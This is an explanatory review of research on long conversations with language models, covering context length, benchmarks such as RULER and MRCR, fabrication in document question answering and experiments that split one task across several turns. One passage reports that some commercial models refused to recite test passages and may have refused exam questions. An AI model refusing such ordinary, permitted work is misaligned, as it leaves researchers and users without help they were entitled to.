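# Fluent Prose and Failing Reasoning in Long Conversations with Language Models

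## The claim and the terms used to test it

Large language models are programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, and people use these assistants for tasks that take dozens of messages, such as planning an event or revising a contract. In a long conversation, a model can keep writing smooth, confident prose while it contradicts its earlier replies, misreports a document or drops a requirement the user set at the start. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) quotes users who complain that replies become "less precise, more repetitive, and sometimes subtly wrong" as a chat goes on.

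In an invented exchange, a user planning a two-day workshop for twelve people writes in the first message that the whole event must cost no more than €3,000. Over the next dozen messages, the user and the model settle on a venue for €1,200, catering for €900 and train tickets for €700, which leaves €200. When the user asks for an idea for the last evening, the model replies, "A dinner cruise would round off the programme beautifully. At €45 a head it keeps costs sensible, and it gives the group a relaxed setting in which to talk over the day." The grammar and tone are faultless, but twelve places cost €540, which brings the total to €3,340. To find the mistake, a reader has to go back to the first message for the budget and add up the costs.

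*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) describes how such a mistake could spread. A model gets a total wrong in an early turn and builds every later reply on it. The replies remain "fluent, mutually consistent and locally coherent", and the company running the system has no answer key, so it sees no sign of the error.

### How a conversation reaches the model

A turn is one message from the user and the model's reply. Models read and write in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token of English text is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once, including the reply it is writing. According to Anthropic's developer page *Context windows*, most current Claude models have a window of one million tokens. That is roughly 750,000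 English words, so few ordinary chats come near the limit.

The model stores nothing from one turn to the next. Each request is "independent and stateless", in the words of OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers. The application therefore sends the earlier user messages and model replies again with every new message, and this resent material is the conversation history. If u stands for a user message and r for a reply, the model's input at turn t is

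C(t) = (u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂, …, rₜ₋₁, uₜ).

In the workshop example, the budget limit is in u₁, and the model processes it again for each reply. A late breach of the limit therefore differs from human forgetting, because the limit was in the input but the reply didn't reflect it. This holds only if the history is complete. As Anthropic notes, chat interfaces can drop the oldest messages when the window fills, and a service can replace early parts of the conversation with a summary. Experimenters have to rule out both before they can attribute a broken requirement to the model's reasoning.

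### Surface fluency and reasoning integrity

Surface fluency is how grammatical, smooth and well organised a text is, whether or not it is true. Reasoning integrity covers logical consistency, source fidelity and constraint tracking. A model fails at logical consistency if it writes that a museum closes on Mondays and later schedules a Monday visit there. It fails at source fidelity if the user pastes in a contract that allows free cancellation up to 30 days before the event and the reply gives the deadline as 60 days. Constraint tracking means keeping to the requirements a user has set, including later changes to them. The dinner cruise fails at this, as would a reply that kept to a €3,000 limit after the user had raised it to €3,500.

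Local coherence is the absence of contradiction between neighbouring steps of one reply, a weaker property than logical consistency. Şenol measures it by splitting a reply into steps, estimating the probability that each step contradicts the one before, and subtracting the average probability from one. A reply that starts from a wrong total and calculates correctly from there can get a perfect score.

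One common measure of fluency is perplexity, which captures how predictable a text is to a language model. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a guide from a company that hosts open models, defines it in a form equivalent to

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(token) ),

where N is the number of tokens and p(token) is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. In plain words: take the logarithm of each probability, average them, reverse the sign and undo the logarithm. A model that gave every token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely continuations. The lowest possible value is 1, for a text the model predicts with certainty. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling*, list perplexity among the measures of fluency,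 with lower values meaning more fluent text, though a very low value can accompany a wrong prediction, as Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved.

Perplexity also depends on how much earlier text the model has in view. In a Hugging Face example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a perplexity of 19.44 on a test text split into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens. The same model's perplexity on the same text is 16.44 when the blocks overlap so that it nearly always has at least 512 earlier tokens in view.

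Researchers also use model judges, language models that score or compare other models' replies, mainly because human grading is slow and laborious. Huang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 as a judge. At each turn, GPT-5 received the conversation and two candidate replies in random order, then picked a winner or declared a tie, once for quality and once for staying on topic. The quality criterion covered both accuracy and clarity, so a verdict on quality can mix correctness with fluency. Because a long history might distract the judge as well as the model under test, Huang and colleagues ran a second version in which the judge received only the user's side of the earlier conversation.

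### Formal and functional competence

The idea that skill with language and skill at reasoning can exist separately is older than the work on long chats. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) separate formal linguistic competence, knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, from functional linguistic competence, the ability to use language in the world. A writer uses formal competence to put "are" rather than "is" after "the dogs in my bedroom". Functional competence draws on logic, world knowledge, social understanding and what the researchers call situation modelling, which means keeping track of people, objects and events as a conversation unfolds. Remembering how much of a budget is left is one example.

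Mahowald and colleagues base their argument on evidence from the human brain. Imaging studies show that the areas that respond to sentences do not respond to arithmetic or logical problems, and people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language, can still play chess and do sums. In the models of the time, up to GPT-4, they found that formal competence in English was close to the human level but functional competence was uneven. For example, models show some grasp of the construction in "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but when told that the syntax has improved, they can struggle to infer from the sentence that the semantics has too. Mahowald and colleagues also describe a fallacy in which readers take long stretches of coherent text as a sign of knowledge and reasoning, because coherent text from people usually comes with both.

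It is less clear whether the separation exists inside the models. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, searched five models for circuits, small parts of the network sufficient for a task, using five formal and five functional tasks. Formal and functional circuits overlapped little, as the theory predicts. But the formal circuits also overlapped little with one another, which counts against a single language module. Formal circuits did perform other formal tasks better than functional circuits did, so formal tasks may share some machinery. Evidence from training is more suggestive. In *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), a model began to write well-formed prose after between 5 and 13 billion tokens of training, without a matching jump in its scores on school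 mathematics and commonsense tests.

All of this compares abilities across kinds of task. It shows that a divergence could occur within one conversation, but it does not imply that functional performance will be worse at turn 40 than at turn 2. The gap has also narrowed. Hanna and colleagues attribute marked improvements in reasoning to intensive later training.

### Three claims and what would refute them

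The complaint that a model "still sounds good but has lost the thread" contains three claims. The decline claim is that reasoning integrity falls as a conversation goes on. The fluency claim is that surface fluency holds or rises over the same period. The masking claim is that replies get good or steady quality ratings from fluency measures, or from readers swayed by fluency, while their correctness falls. There is far more direct evidence for the decline claim than for the other two.

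If accuracy stayed flat over many turns on equally difficult questions, that would refute the claim that reasoning declines. But it is hard to keep the difficulty equal. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark of real patients' medical questions and their follow-ups, the average score a model judge gave GPT-5 fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 by the second follow-up. The model may have got worse, or patients may ask harder questions once they have the basics. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

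Tests that pile up requirements have a related problem, because accuracy can fall even if the model handles each requirement as well as before. In *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026), the accuracy of the open model gpt-oss-120b dropped from 93% at turn one to 40% at turn ten, and that of the smaller Qwen3-8B from 72% to 6%. The paper links the steep drop to the growing chance of breaking at least one requirement as the list gets longer. For a rough calculation, suppose each turn adds one requirement and failures are independent. A model that keeps any single requirement 93% of the time will keep all ten 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰), and one that starts at 72% will end near 4%. On those assumptions, most of the fall would appear without any decline in how well the models handled each requirement, though the user would still get a bad reply.

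Papers also differ in whether they report a decline in percentage points or as a relative drop. A fall from 90% to 65% is 25 percentage points, but a relative drop of 28%, because 25 is 28% of 90. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) reports average scores of 90% with the full task in one message and 65% with the same task spread over several turns, while its abstract gives an average drop of 39%. These figures are compatible if the 39% is an average of separate relative drops, because losing the same number of points is a larger relative drop when the starting score is low. For example, if the score falls from 95 to 85 on one task and from 40 to 10 on another, the average score falls from 67.5 to 47.5, a relative drop of about 30%, but the separate relative drops of 11% and 75% average 43%.

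The fluency claim could mean that the prose stays as polished or that it becomes more polished, and each version needs different evidence. To show that it stays as polished, a researcher has to decide in advance how large a loss of fluency would matter, and then show that any real loss is smaller. Failing to detect a change is not enough, because a small sample could miss a moderate decline. To show that the prose becomes more polished, a researcher needs a rise beyond chance and some reason to think the rise is in the prose. Falling perplexity would not be enough, because late replies have more earlier text as context, and the GPT-2 case shows that this alone can lower perplexity. If fluency stayed level, that would refute the claim that it rises but not the claim that it holds steady. Late replies that were clearly less grammatical or worse organised would refute both claims, and the users'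 complaint about repetition, if confirmed, would at least weaken them.

Testing the masking claim requires ratings and correctness measurements for the same replies. Ratings that fell in step with accuracy would refute it. The decline and fluency claims do not imply it, because a reader who adds up the workshop bill will mark down the dinner cruise reply however well it reads. Perplexity does not measure correctness, so it is not faulty if it stays flat while answers go wrong, but treating it as a check on quality does harm.

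### Length, turns, piecemeal information and the model's own replies

The term "long conversation" combines four things that usually increase together: the length of the input, the number of turns, how widely information is spread across messages, and the amount of the model's own writing in its context. Each can occur without the others. For example, a 300-page contract followed by one question is a long input in a single turn, while twenty quick, unrelated questions take many turns but contain very little text.

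Length probably does some harm by itself; Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows. But it does not seem to explain everything that goes wrong over many turns. In *FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark in which models build web pages over a conversation, cutting the context limit from 30,000 to 10,000 tokens raised one of Claude-4-Sonnet's scores from 42.0 to 47.8, still well below the 76.1 recorded on the single-turn version of the task. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) includes two controls, one with long but irrelevant earlier turns and one with all the linked instructions in a single long prompt. The long prompt lowered performance somewhat, but models still did substantially better with it than when the same instructions arrived turn by turn. According to the paper, neither length nor the complexity of the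 instructions explains the drop alone.

Receiving information piecemeal is also a separate condition, because the model may answer before it has what it needs. Laban and Hayashi create this condition by sharding, which means splitting one complete instruction into pieces and revealing at most one per turn. As a control, they list all the pieces in one message, so the model sees the same altered wording but has all the information at once.

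Users are least likely to think of the model's own replies as a factor, though these make up much of the history and any error in them becomes input at the next turn. To isolate their effect, Huang and colleagues keep the user's messages and replace each earlier reply with a placeholder. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) likewise takes the user messages of a finished conversation as given and estimates how much the accumulated replies affect the model's later behaviour. Removing the replies also shortens the input and shifts the position of every message, as Şenol points out about his own version of the comparison, so a gain in accuracy cannot be attributed entirely to the absence of their content.

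## Tests with one long input

Length is the easiest to study by itself of the four factors that grow together in a long conversation. A researcher gives the model one long text with one question, then repeats the test with a shorter text. The input contains no earlier turns and none of the model's own writing.

The meaning of "long" has changed quickly. Liu and colleagues describe context windows growing from 4,000 tokens to 128,000, then to one million and in one case ten million. *You don't need long context* (2026) defines long context as starting at roughly 256,000 tokens, or about 190,000 English words. Results below 30,000 tokens are often more relevant to everyday chats.

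### From planted sentences to linked facts

The best-known early test, from 2023, is the needle in a haystack. The tester plants one out-of-place sentence in a long text, such as a collection of essays, and asks the model a question that the sentence answers. A model can pass by matching words in the question to words in the planted sentence, so a pass is weak evidence that it can reason over the whole text.

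Later benchmarks make this shortcut less useful. RULER, from 2024, includes tasks with linked facts. For example, one line sets a variable to a number, another line thousands of words later sets a second variable equal to the first, and the model has to list every variable with that number. Other RULER tasks require gathering items from across the text or answering questions from many documents. NoLiMa uses a single planted sentence again but avoids repeating its words in the question. If the workshop notes contained the line "Marta has coeliac disease", a question in this style would be "Who can't eat the sandwiches?" The question and the line have no words in common, so the model has to connect the illness to the bread itself.

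In MRCR, short for multi-round coreference resolution, the input is a long chat written in advance. The user makes several nearly identical requests, such as eight requests for a poem about the same animal, with other requests in between. The model has to reproduce one of the replies, such as the third poem, and its score depends on how closely the output matches the original. GraphWalks fills the input with a list of links between the nodes of a network. In its breadth-first search (BFS) version, the model has to name the nodes a given number of links away from a starting point, and missing one link can make the answer wrong.

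The position of the relevant passage can also affect accuracy. Research on earlier models found that accuracy was highest with the passage at the beginning or end of the input and lowest with it in the middle, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". The pattern persists in some recent systems. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports accuracy by position for two recent Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, and for Jev, a system that chooses among fixed options instead of writing freely. On BABILong, a benchmark that hides simple facts in long text, all three did worst when the supporting sentence was near the middle. Accuracy also fell as the inputs grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, lengths that a chat could reach in an afternoon.

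### Which tests are nearly solved

The plain retrieval tests no longer separate the best models. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER as "largely saturated for frontier models", meaning that their scores are close to the maximum. The paper treats OOLONG-synth as not yet saturated. In that benchmark, a model has to classify many items spread through a long document and then answer questions about the totals.

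MRCR is harder, and scores on it have both risen and fallen. The table gives results for its second version, taken from press and vendor summaries. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reports the jump from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and R&D World quotes Google's own evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison of Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 comes from allthings.how, which summarises Anthropic's system card, the technical report published with a model. The GPT-5.5 figure comes from CodingFleet, a vendor's blog that lists OpenAI among its sources.

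| Model | Shorter input | 1 million tokens | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 18.5% | The Decoder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% (128K) | 26.3% | R&D World |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% (256K) | 78.3% | allthings.how |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% (256K) | 32.2% | allthings.how |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 74.0% | CodingFleet |

Unusually, Opus 4.7 scored less than half as high as its predecessor at one million tokens, even though it was clearly better at software engineering. A stronger model is therefore not necessarily better at handling long inputs. On GraphWalks, Anthropic's models have been improving. jc-aiwiki, a third-party summary of benchmark results, lists a June 2026 score of 79.4 for Claude Fable 5 on the BFS version at one million tokens, compared with 68.1 for Opus 4.8. All these figures predate Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2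 Astra, so they probably understate what the best models can now do.

High retrieval scores can also hide weaknesses at other tasks. In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two other commercial models inputs of 512,000 tokens. The models scored near the maximum on recall tasks, where the answer is a fact stated in the text. They did far worse on some tests of state tracking, which means working out the current state after a long series of changes. In one task, the model has to track balls under cups that repeatedly change places, and in another it has to keep count of coins as they move between piles. On these two tasks and on a simulated stock market, the models were often no better than crude strategies such as guessing. Keeping a running total for the workshop budget is a smaller task of the same kind.

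Across a wider set of models, scores fell by up to 80% as the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. A longer cup game also has more swaps, and one missed swap ruins the result, so length is not the only thing that changes. The rules of the test matter too. Yen and colleagues told the models not to rely on code and gave reasoning models about 16,000 extra tokens to reason in. Many of those models worked through the swaps one by one and ran out of tokens. But raising the limit to 32,000 brought no further improvement overall.

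The other half of the benchmark gives better evidence about the effect of length. Its tasks require a model to learn a pattern from examples, such as how a particular chess player tends to move, and more examples should make this easier. Performance sometimes rose at moderate lengths, then declined at longer ones.

Harder tasks can also lower performance when length stays fixed. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several baseline tasks at 128,000 tokens, but that performance "uniformly crashes" when the tasks become harder. A model's score therefore applies only to that task at that length, and two benchmarks with the same token count can give opposite impressions.

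### The effect of length alone

If models can find almost any fact in a long text, they should in principle answer questions about it as well as they would with a short one. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested this directly. They took short problems that models usually solve and split each into evidence and question. The evidence went at the start of the input, the question at the end, and filler in between:

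[evidence] [filler] [question]

The tests used school mathematics problems, multiple-choice exam questions, programming exercises and a very simple task created for the study, in which the model received the values of 50 variables and had to add up three of them. A separate run tested whether the model could still retrieve the material at that length. The model had to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and any deviation counted as a failure.

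The first filler was a set of essays. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems perfectly, the same number as without filler, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower. On the addition task, most of the drop in accuracy came early. By about 7,000 tokens, Llama's accuracy had fallen 59 points from 96%, while its recitation score had fallen only 8 points. The accuracy of Mistral 7B, another small open model, fell 44 points from 68%, and its recitation score fell 2 points. Seven thousand tokens is a little over 5,000 words, well within the length of an ordinary long chat.

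Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. The losses were generally smaller, but at 30,000 tokens Llama was still down 48 points on the addition task and Mistral was down 30 on school mathematics. In one example, the prompt gives x1 as 100, x2 as equal to x1 and x3 as x2 plus 46, followed by 25,000 spaces and the question of what x3 is. The model's answer is numbered and well formed, but it contradicts itself within a few lines. Step 2 correctly states that x2 is 100, then step 5 says "we do not have the value of x2", and the model concludes that nobody can determine x3 without more information. One example can't establish how common such replies are.

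In one of two further versions of the test, Du and colleagues put the spaces first and the evidence directly before the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral, so the distance between the evidence and the question can't fully explain the drop.

The other worry is that a model able to copy a passage might still fail to use it while solving the problem, since reciting and solving took place in separate runs. To address this, Du and colleagues masked the filler, so that the model could use only the evidence and the question, and the filler only added distance between them. At 30,000 masked tokens, scores fell by 7.9 to 50 points across the two models and four tasks. The largest drop was in Llama's score on the programming exercises, which went from 57.3% to 7.3%. The visible text was the same as in the short version, so the distance between its parts must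 have caused the fall. Du and colleagues connect this to earlier research that attributes the problem to uneven training on different positions in a text.

The evidence for larger models is much weaker. With blank filler, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no mistakes on the addition task at any length. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o scored 7 points lower on school mathematics and 1 point lower on the exam questions than with no filler, while Gemini scored 6.2 points higher on the mathematics. The abstract reports performance drops of 13.9% to 85%, but neither model ever lost as much as 13.9% of its starting score in this experiment.

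An Anthropic model's score on the exam questions fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so a score this low suggests refusals or answers in the wrong format more than lost ability. Du and colleagues also did not run the recitation check on the commercial models, because they sometimes refused to recite. The claim that length hurts "despite perfect retrieval" is therefore based on only two small, older open models.

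Their remedy is to have the model first recite the relevant evidence, then solve the problem in a new, short prompt containing only that evidence and the question. This raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics with 26,250 tokens of essay filler from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o, which had less room to improve, gained up to 4 points on one of the RULER question-answering tasks. The method works only if the model recites the right evidence, which is much harder in a messy conversation than in a test with all the evidence in one block.

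Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, add no filler and leave each reading-comprehension question at its natural length. They report that scores for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, fall sharply from about 0.56 to 0.30 once the input takes up 40% to 50% of the context window. The texts are more natural, but the result is weaker evidence about length because the short and long inputs are different questions about different texts, many from different datasets. The long ones may be harder for reasons other than length.

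In work that takes many dependent steps, length may not be the main problem. *ProgramDistill* (2026) tests coding agents on web application repairs, with up to eight dependent repairs per task. As the number of repairs rose from one to eight, the typical prompt grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens and the average score fell from 83.4% to 23.1%. Most of the growth in length came by the fourth repair, but scores kept falling after that. Scores also fell with the number of repairs among runs of similar length.

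A long context can also help, because it may hold information the model needs. *EdgeBench* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.8 with context windows of 200,000 and one million tokens on 42 tasks lasting up to twelve hours. The model scored higher with the larger window at every checkpoint, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. This is consistent with the findings of Du and colleagues, who deliberately used worthless filler. In real use, the harm from extra tokens has to be weighed against the value of what they contain, and cutting the history short could easily make the model perform worse.

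### Fabrication in long document collections

The largest study of long inputs is Roig (2026), *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, from the company Kamiwaza AI. It tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, using 172 billion tokens in all. Roig fills a database with invented people, organisations and facts, then generates documents from it with fixed templates. A program can mark every reply without a model judge because the correct answers are already in the database, and no model can have seen the material in training because it is invented.

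Some questions are about a single document, while others require counting or comparing across many. A third kind, meant as a trap, is about someone or something that appears nowhere in the documents, or about a detail that a particular document leaves out. Roig calls a specific answer to such a question a fabrication. It is a clear failure of source fidelity, because the correct reply is that the documents don't contain the answer.

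Twenty-six of the models took the test at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. At the longer length, their accuracy was lower by a median of 10.4 percentage points, and 19 of them fabricated more. Among the capable models, GLM 4.7 lost the least accuracy, falling from 86.4% to 83.2%, and it fabricated less. Llama 3.3 70B lost the most, falling from 66.6% to 38.4%, while its fabrication rate rose from 41.7% to 53.9%. Only the tiny Llama 3.2 1B improved, but it answered fewer than three in ten questions correctly at either length. DeepSeek V3.1 had the highest score at 128,000 tokens, 90.5%.

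Eleven models went on to 200,000 tokens, where their accuracy was on average 23.9 points below their 32,000-token scores.

| Model | Accuracy at 32K | Accuracy at 128K | Accuracy at 200K | Fabrication at 200K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 93.9% | 87.9% | 82.7% | 11.2% |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4% | 83.2% | 57.1% | 46.7% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3% | 85.8% | 37.7% | 71.6% |

GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens and were still close at 128,000. A buyer who saw only those two scores would have had no warning of the third. The same is true of GLM 4.7, which looked like the most robust model in the study until the last step.

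Part of the decline in accuracy comes from the task itself, since a longer input contains more documents and adding up figures from all of them takes more work. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 60.7% on questions across documents, but only from 92.9% to 81.7% on questions about one document. The trap questions are better evidence of the effect of length itself. Noticing that a person is missing also takes more searching in a longer text, but the model has nothing to add up and can always decline to answer.

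Models that find facts equally well can differ widely in how often they invent them. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air both answered about nine in ten single-document questions correctly at their best settings. But on trap questions, which ask about information the document doesn't contain, Llama fabricated answers 49.5% of the time and GLM 4.5 Air 3.4%. A needle test would rate the two as equals because it only checks whether a model can find a fact that is in the text. It would miss the fabrication, which is the failure that matters most to someone who asks about a clause that isn't in the contract.

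Roig reports each model's results at the temperature where it did best, so everyday results could be worse. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. He ran the experiments in late 2025, but many of the models had come out in 2024, and none were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The effect is in the same direction as in the other studies, but its size probably doesn't carry over to the best current systems.

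### One answer, and no score for the prose

Du and colleagues compare their set-up to a long chat in which the model needs something from an early message, but their filler is essays or empty space, and nobody changes a requirement halfway through. MRCR is closer to a real conversation because its input is a chat, but the model under test didn't write the replies in it. The model also answers only once, so a mistake never becomes part of the input for a later turn. These experiments can show only that length is one plausible cause of trouble in long conversations.

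These tests also bear only on the claim of decline. The scoring programs check whether a reply contains the right number, line of code or name, and a clumsy correct answer scores as high as an elegant one. Nobody rated the writing, so the results can't show whether it stayed fluent as accuracy fell, or whether a reader would have been misled.

Roig comes closest to measuring surface quality by counting replies that ran until they hit the maximum length, usually because the model had started repeating itself. Such loops were rare with inputs of 32,000 tokens and more common with longer ones. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token, Llama 3.1 8B failed this way in 14% of its replies at 128,000 tokens. Long inputs can therefore damage the fluency of a reply as well as its content.

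The loops nearly disappeared at a temperature of 1.0. GLM 4.6 ran on in just 0.14% of its replies at 200,000 tokens, but most of its replies were still wrong. Its accuracy at that length was below 38% at every temperature.

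## Experiments that split one task across several turns

Users often begin with a vague request and add details over several messages, and the model replies to each one. Laban and Hayashi built the best-known test of this situation. Their paper won a best paper award at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, according to the project's code page, Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026). Several later studies reuse the test's problems.

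### From one instruction to several messages

The experiment starts from problems in existing single-message benchmarks. In one, Jay is preparing for a snowball fight with his sister. He can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. Sharding splits this problem into five pieces: the question of when Jay will be ready, the fight with his sister, the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60, and the melting rate.

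If the user reveals the pieces in that order, a model that divides 60 by 20 after the fourth message gets 3 hours, which is correct on the information so far. The fifth message introduces melting, which removes 8 snowballs an hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. The model has to redo the calculation rather than adjust its earlier answer. If it only added the 1.2 hours needed to replace the 24 snowballs that melt in the first 3 hours, it would get 4.2 hours, which is too short because snowballs keep melting during the extra time.

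GPT-4o proposed the pieces, and Laban and Hayashi then checked that no information was missing. They ran each problem ten times in its original wording, ten times with all the pieces in one list, and ten times with the list shuffled. They discarded any problem on which either list scored below 80% of the original wording's score, and reviewed the rest by hand.

A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It is given all the pieces and the conversation so far, picks the piece that fits best, and rewords it to sound natural. The order of the pieces can therefore vary, and if the model under test asks a question, the simulated user can reply with the relevant piece. The model under test is not told that details will arrive gradually, and it can ask, discuss or answer. A program scores every full answer, and the conversation ends when an answer is right or the pieces run out.

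Laban and Hayashi scored each conversation by its best answer. This should favour split conversations, because the model gets several chances to answer in them and only one when a single message contains the whole task. They also inspected several hundred conversations by hand and found that the simulator's mistakes disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2% of them.

The main experiment has three conditions. In the full condition, the model receives the original instruction in one message. In the concatenated condition, the instruction is split into pieces, which the model receives as a bullet list in one message. In the sharded condition, it receives the pieces over several turns. The six tasks are writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools ("actions"), solving school mathematics problems, writing captions for tables, and summarizing about twenty documents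 with citations. Answers to the first four are marked right or wrong, while captions and summaries are scored from 0 to 100. Laban and Hayashi ran 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times on each of about 600 instructions in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

### How large the loss is

Every model did worse on every task when the instruction arrived in pieces, with an average relative loss of 39%. Scores in the concatenated condition averaged 95.1% of those in the full condition, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The filter accounts for some of that agreement, because it had already removed problems on which models did badly when given the pieces as a list. But the gap between 95% and the 61% for instructions given in pieces is far too large for the filter to explain.

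The loss varied a lot by task and model. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.8 to 36.3 on actions, but only from 97.4 to 68.1 on code. Cohere's Command A fell from 98.5 to 72.0 on actions. The two reasoning models in the experiment, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their thinking before they reply, lost about as much as the others.

The paper's introduction reports a fall from 90% to 65%, but the detailed results average about 67 in the full condition and 40 in the sharded one. Captions and summaries lower both averages, since even the best models scored below 60 on captions and around 30 on summaries. The two falls are similar in points, 25 and 27, but a fall of 27 points from 67 is a relative loss of 40%. The published 39% is the average of the separate relative losses, which is almost the same. Reading it as 39 percentage points overstates the loss by about half.

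### Lost ability or lost reliability

Because each model attempted each instruction ten times, Laban and Hayashi could ask whether it had become worse or only more erratic. For the scores S₁ to S_N from N runs of one instruction, they define three measures:

mean performance = (S₁ + … + S_N) / N

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is meant to measure a model's performance on a good run, and unreliability the gap between a good run and a bad one. Laban and Hayashi average each measure over all the instructions. Aptitude fell by 16% on average from the full to the sharded condition, while unreliability rose by 112%, from about 24 points to 50. For GPT-4.1, aptitude fell from 82 to 71 and unreliability rose from 14 to 47. They conclude that models lose little ability and mostly become unreliable.

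This conclusion is less secure than it looks for the four right-or-wrong tasks. Each run scores either 0 or 100, so ten runs give very coarse percentiles. Linear interpolation, the default in common statistics software, gives the following measures for a single instruction.

| Correct runs out of 10 | Mean | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 9 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
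| 8 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a model gets eight of ten runs right instead of nine, its unreliability rises from 10 to the maximum of 100. Its aptitude stays at 100 until only one run in ten succeeds. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of solving each problem from a full instruction and a 60% chance from a sharded one. Its expected unreliability rises from about 12 to 96, while its aptitude stays close to 100. A uniform fall in the success rate would therefore look almost entirely like a loss of reliability, so on these tasks unreliability partly reflects the average score.

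If a model failed the same 40% of problems on every run and always solved the rest, its aptitude would be 60 and its unreliability zero. The actual results rule out that extreme and show that models can usually still solve a sharded problem on some runs. But two successes in ten runs are enough for a perfect aptitude score, and a user would hardly call that intact ability.

Lowering the temperature does not remove the variation in the sharded condition. At temperature zero, GPT-4o's unreliability dropped from 17.8 to 2.8 in the full condition but remained at about 30 in the sharded condition, even with the simulated user also at zero. Models are not perfectly repeatable even at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

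### Early answers and growing replies

Laban and Hayashi propose four causes based on the conversations. The first is that models answer too soon. On mathematics and code, conversations averaged 30.9 when the first full answer came in the opening fifth and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. A model that answers early has to fill gaps with assumptions, which may persist after the user supplies the real details. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of waiting, though. A conversation stops as soon as an answer is right, so if position is measured as a share of the turns that took place, a correct first answer always counts as late.

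The second proposed cause is that models keep material from their earlier answers. On three of the four tasks in this analysis, the first answer in a sharded conversation was about as long as an answer to the full instruction, and later answers grew longer. Final answers were 20% to 300% longer than answers to a single message. Even correct programs averaged 850 characters in sharded conversations, compared with 668 from a single message, which suggests that they contained leftovers from earlier attempts. In a sample conversation, the user wants a total calorie count for some pastries. Llama 3.1 8B describes four irrelevant pastries in its first reply, keeps updating its assumptions about them, and finally gives the calories for only one kind of muffin.

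Apart from correctness, Laban and Hayashi measured only the length of the writing. A padded answer can still be perfectly fluent, so the growth in length is little evidence of whether surface fluency lasts.

Models also made less use of information from the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, each turn adds new documents, and the citations show which ones the model used. By the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn, but only 8% were to documents from the second turn and 8% to documents from the third. This resembles the "lost in the middle" pattern in single long inputs.

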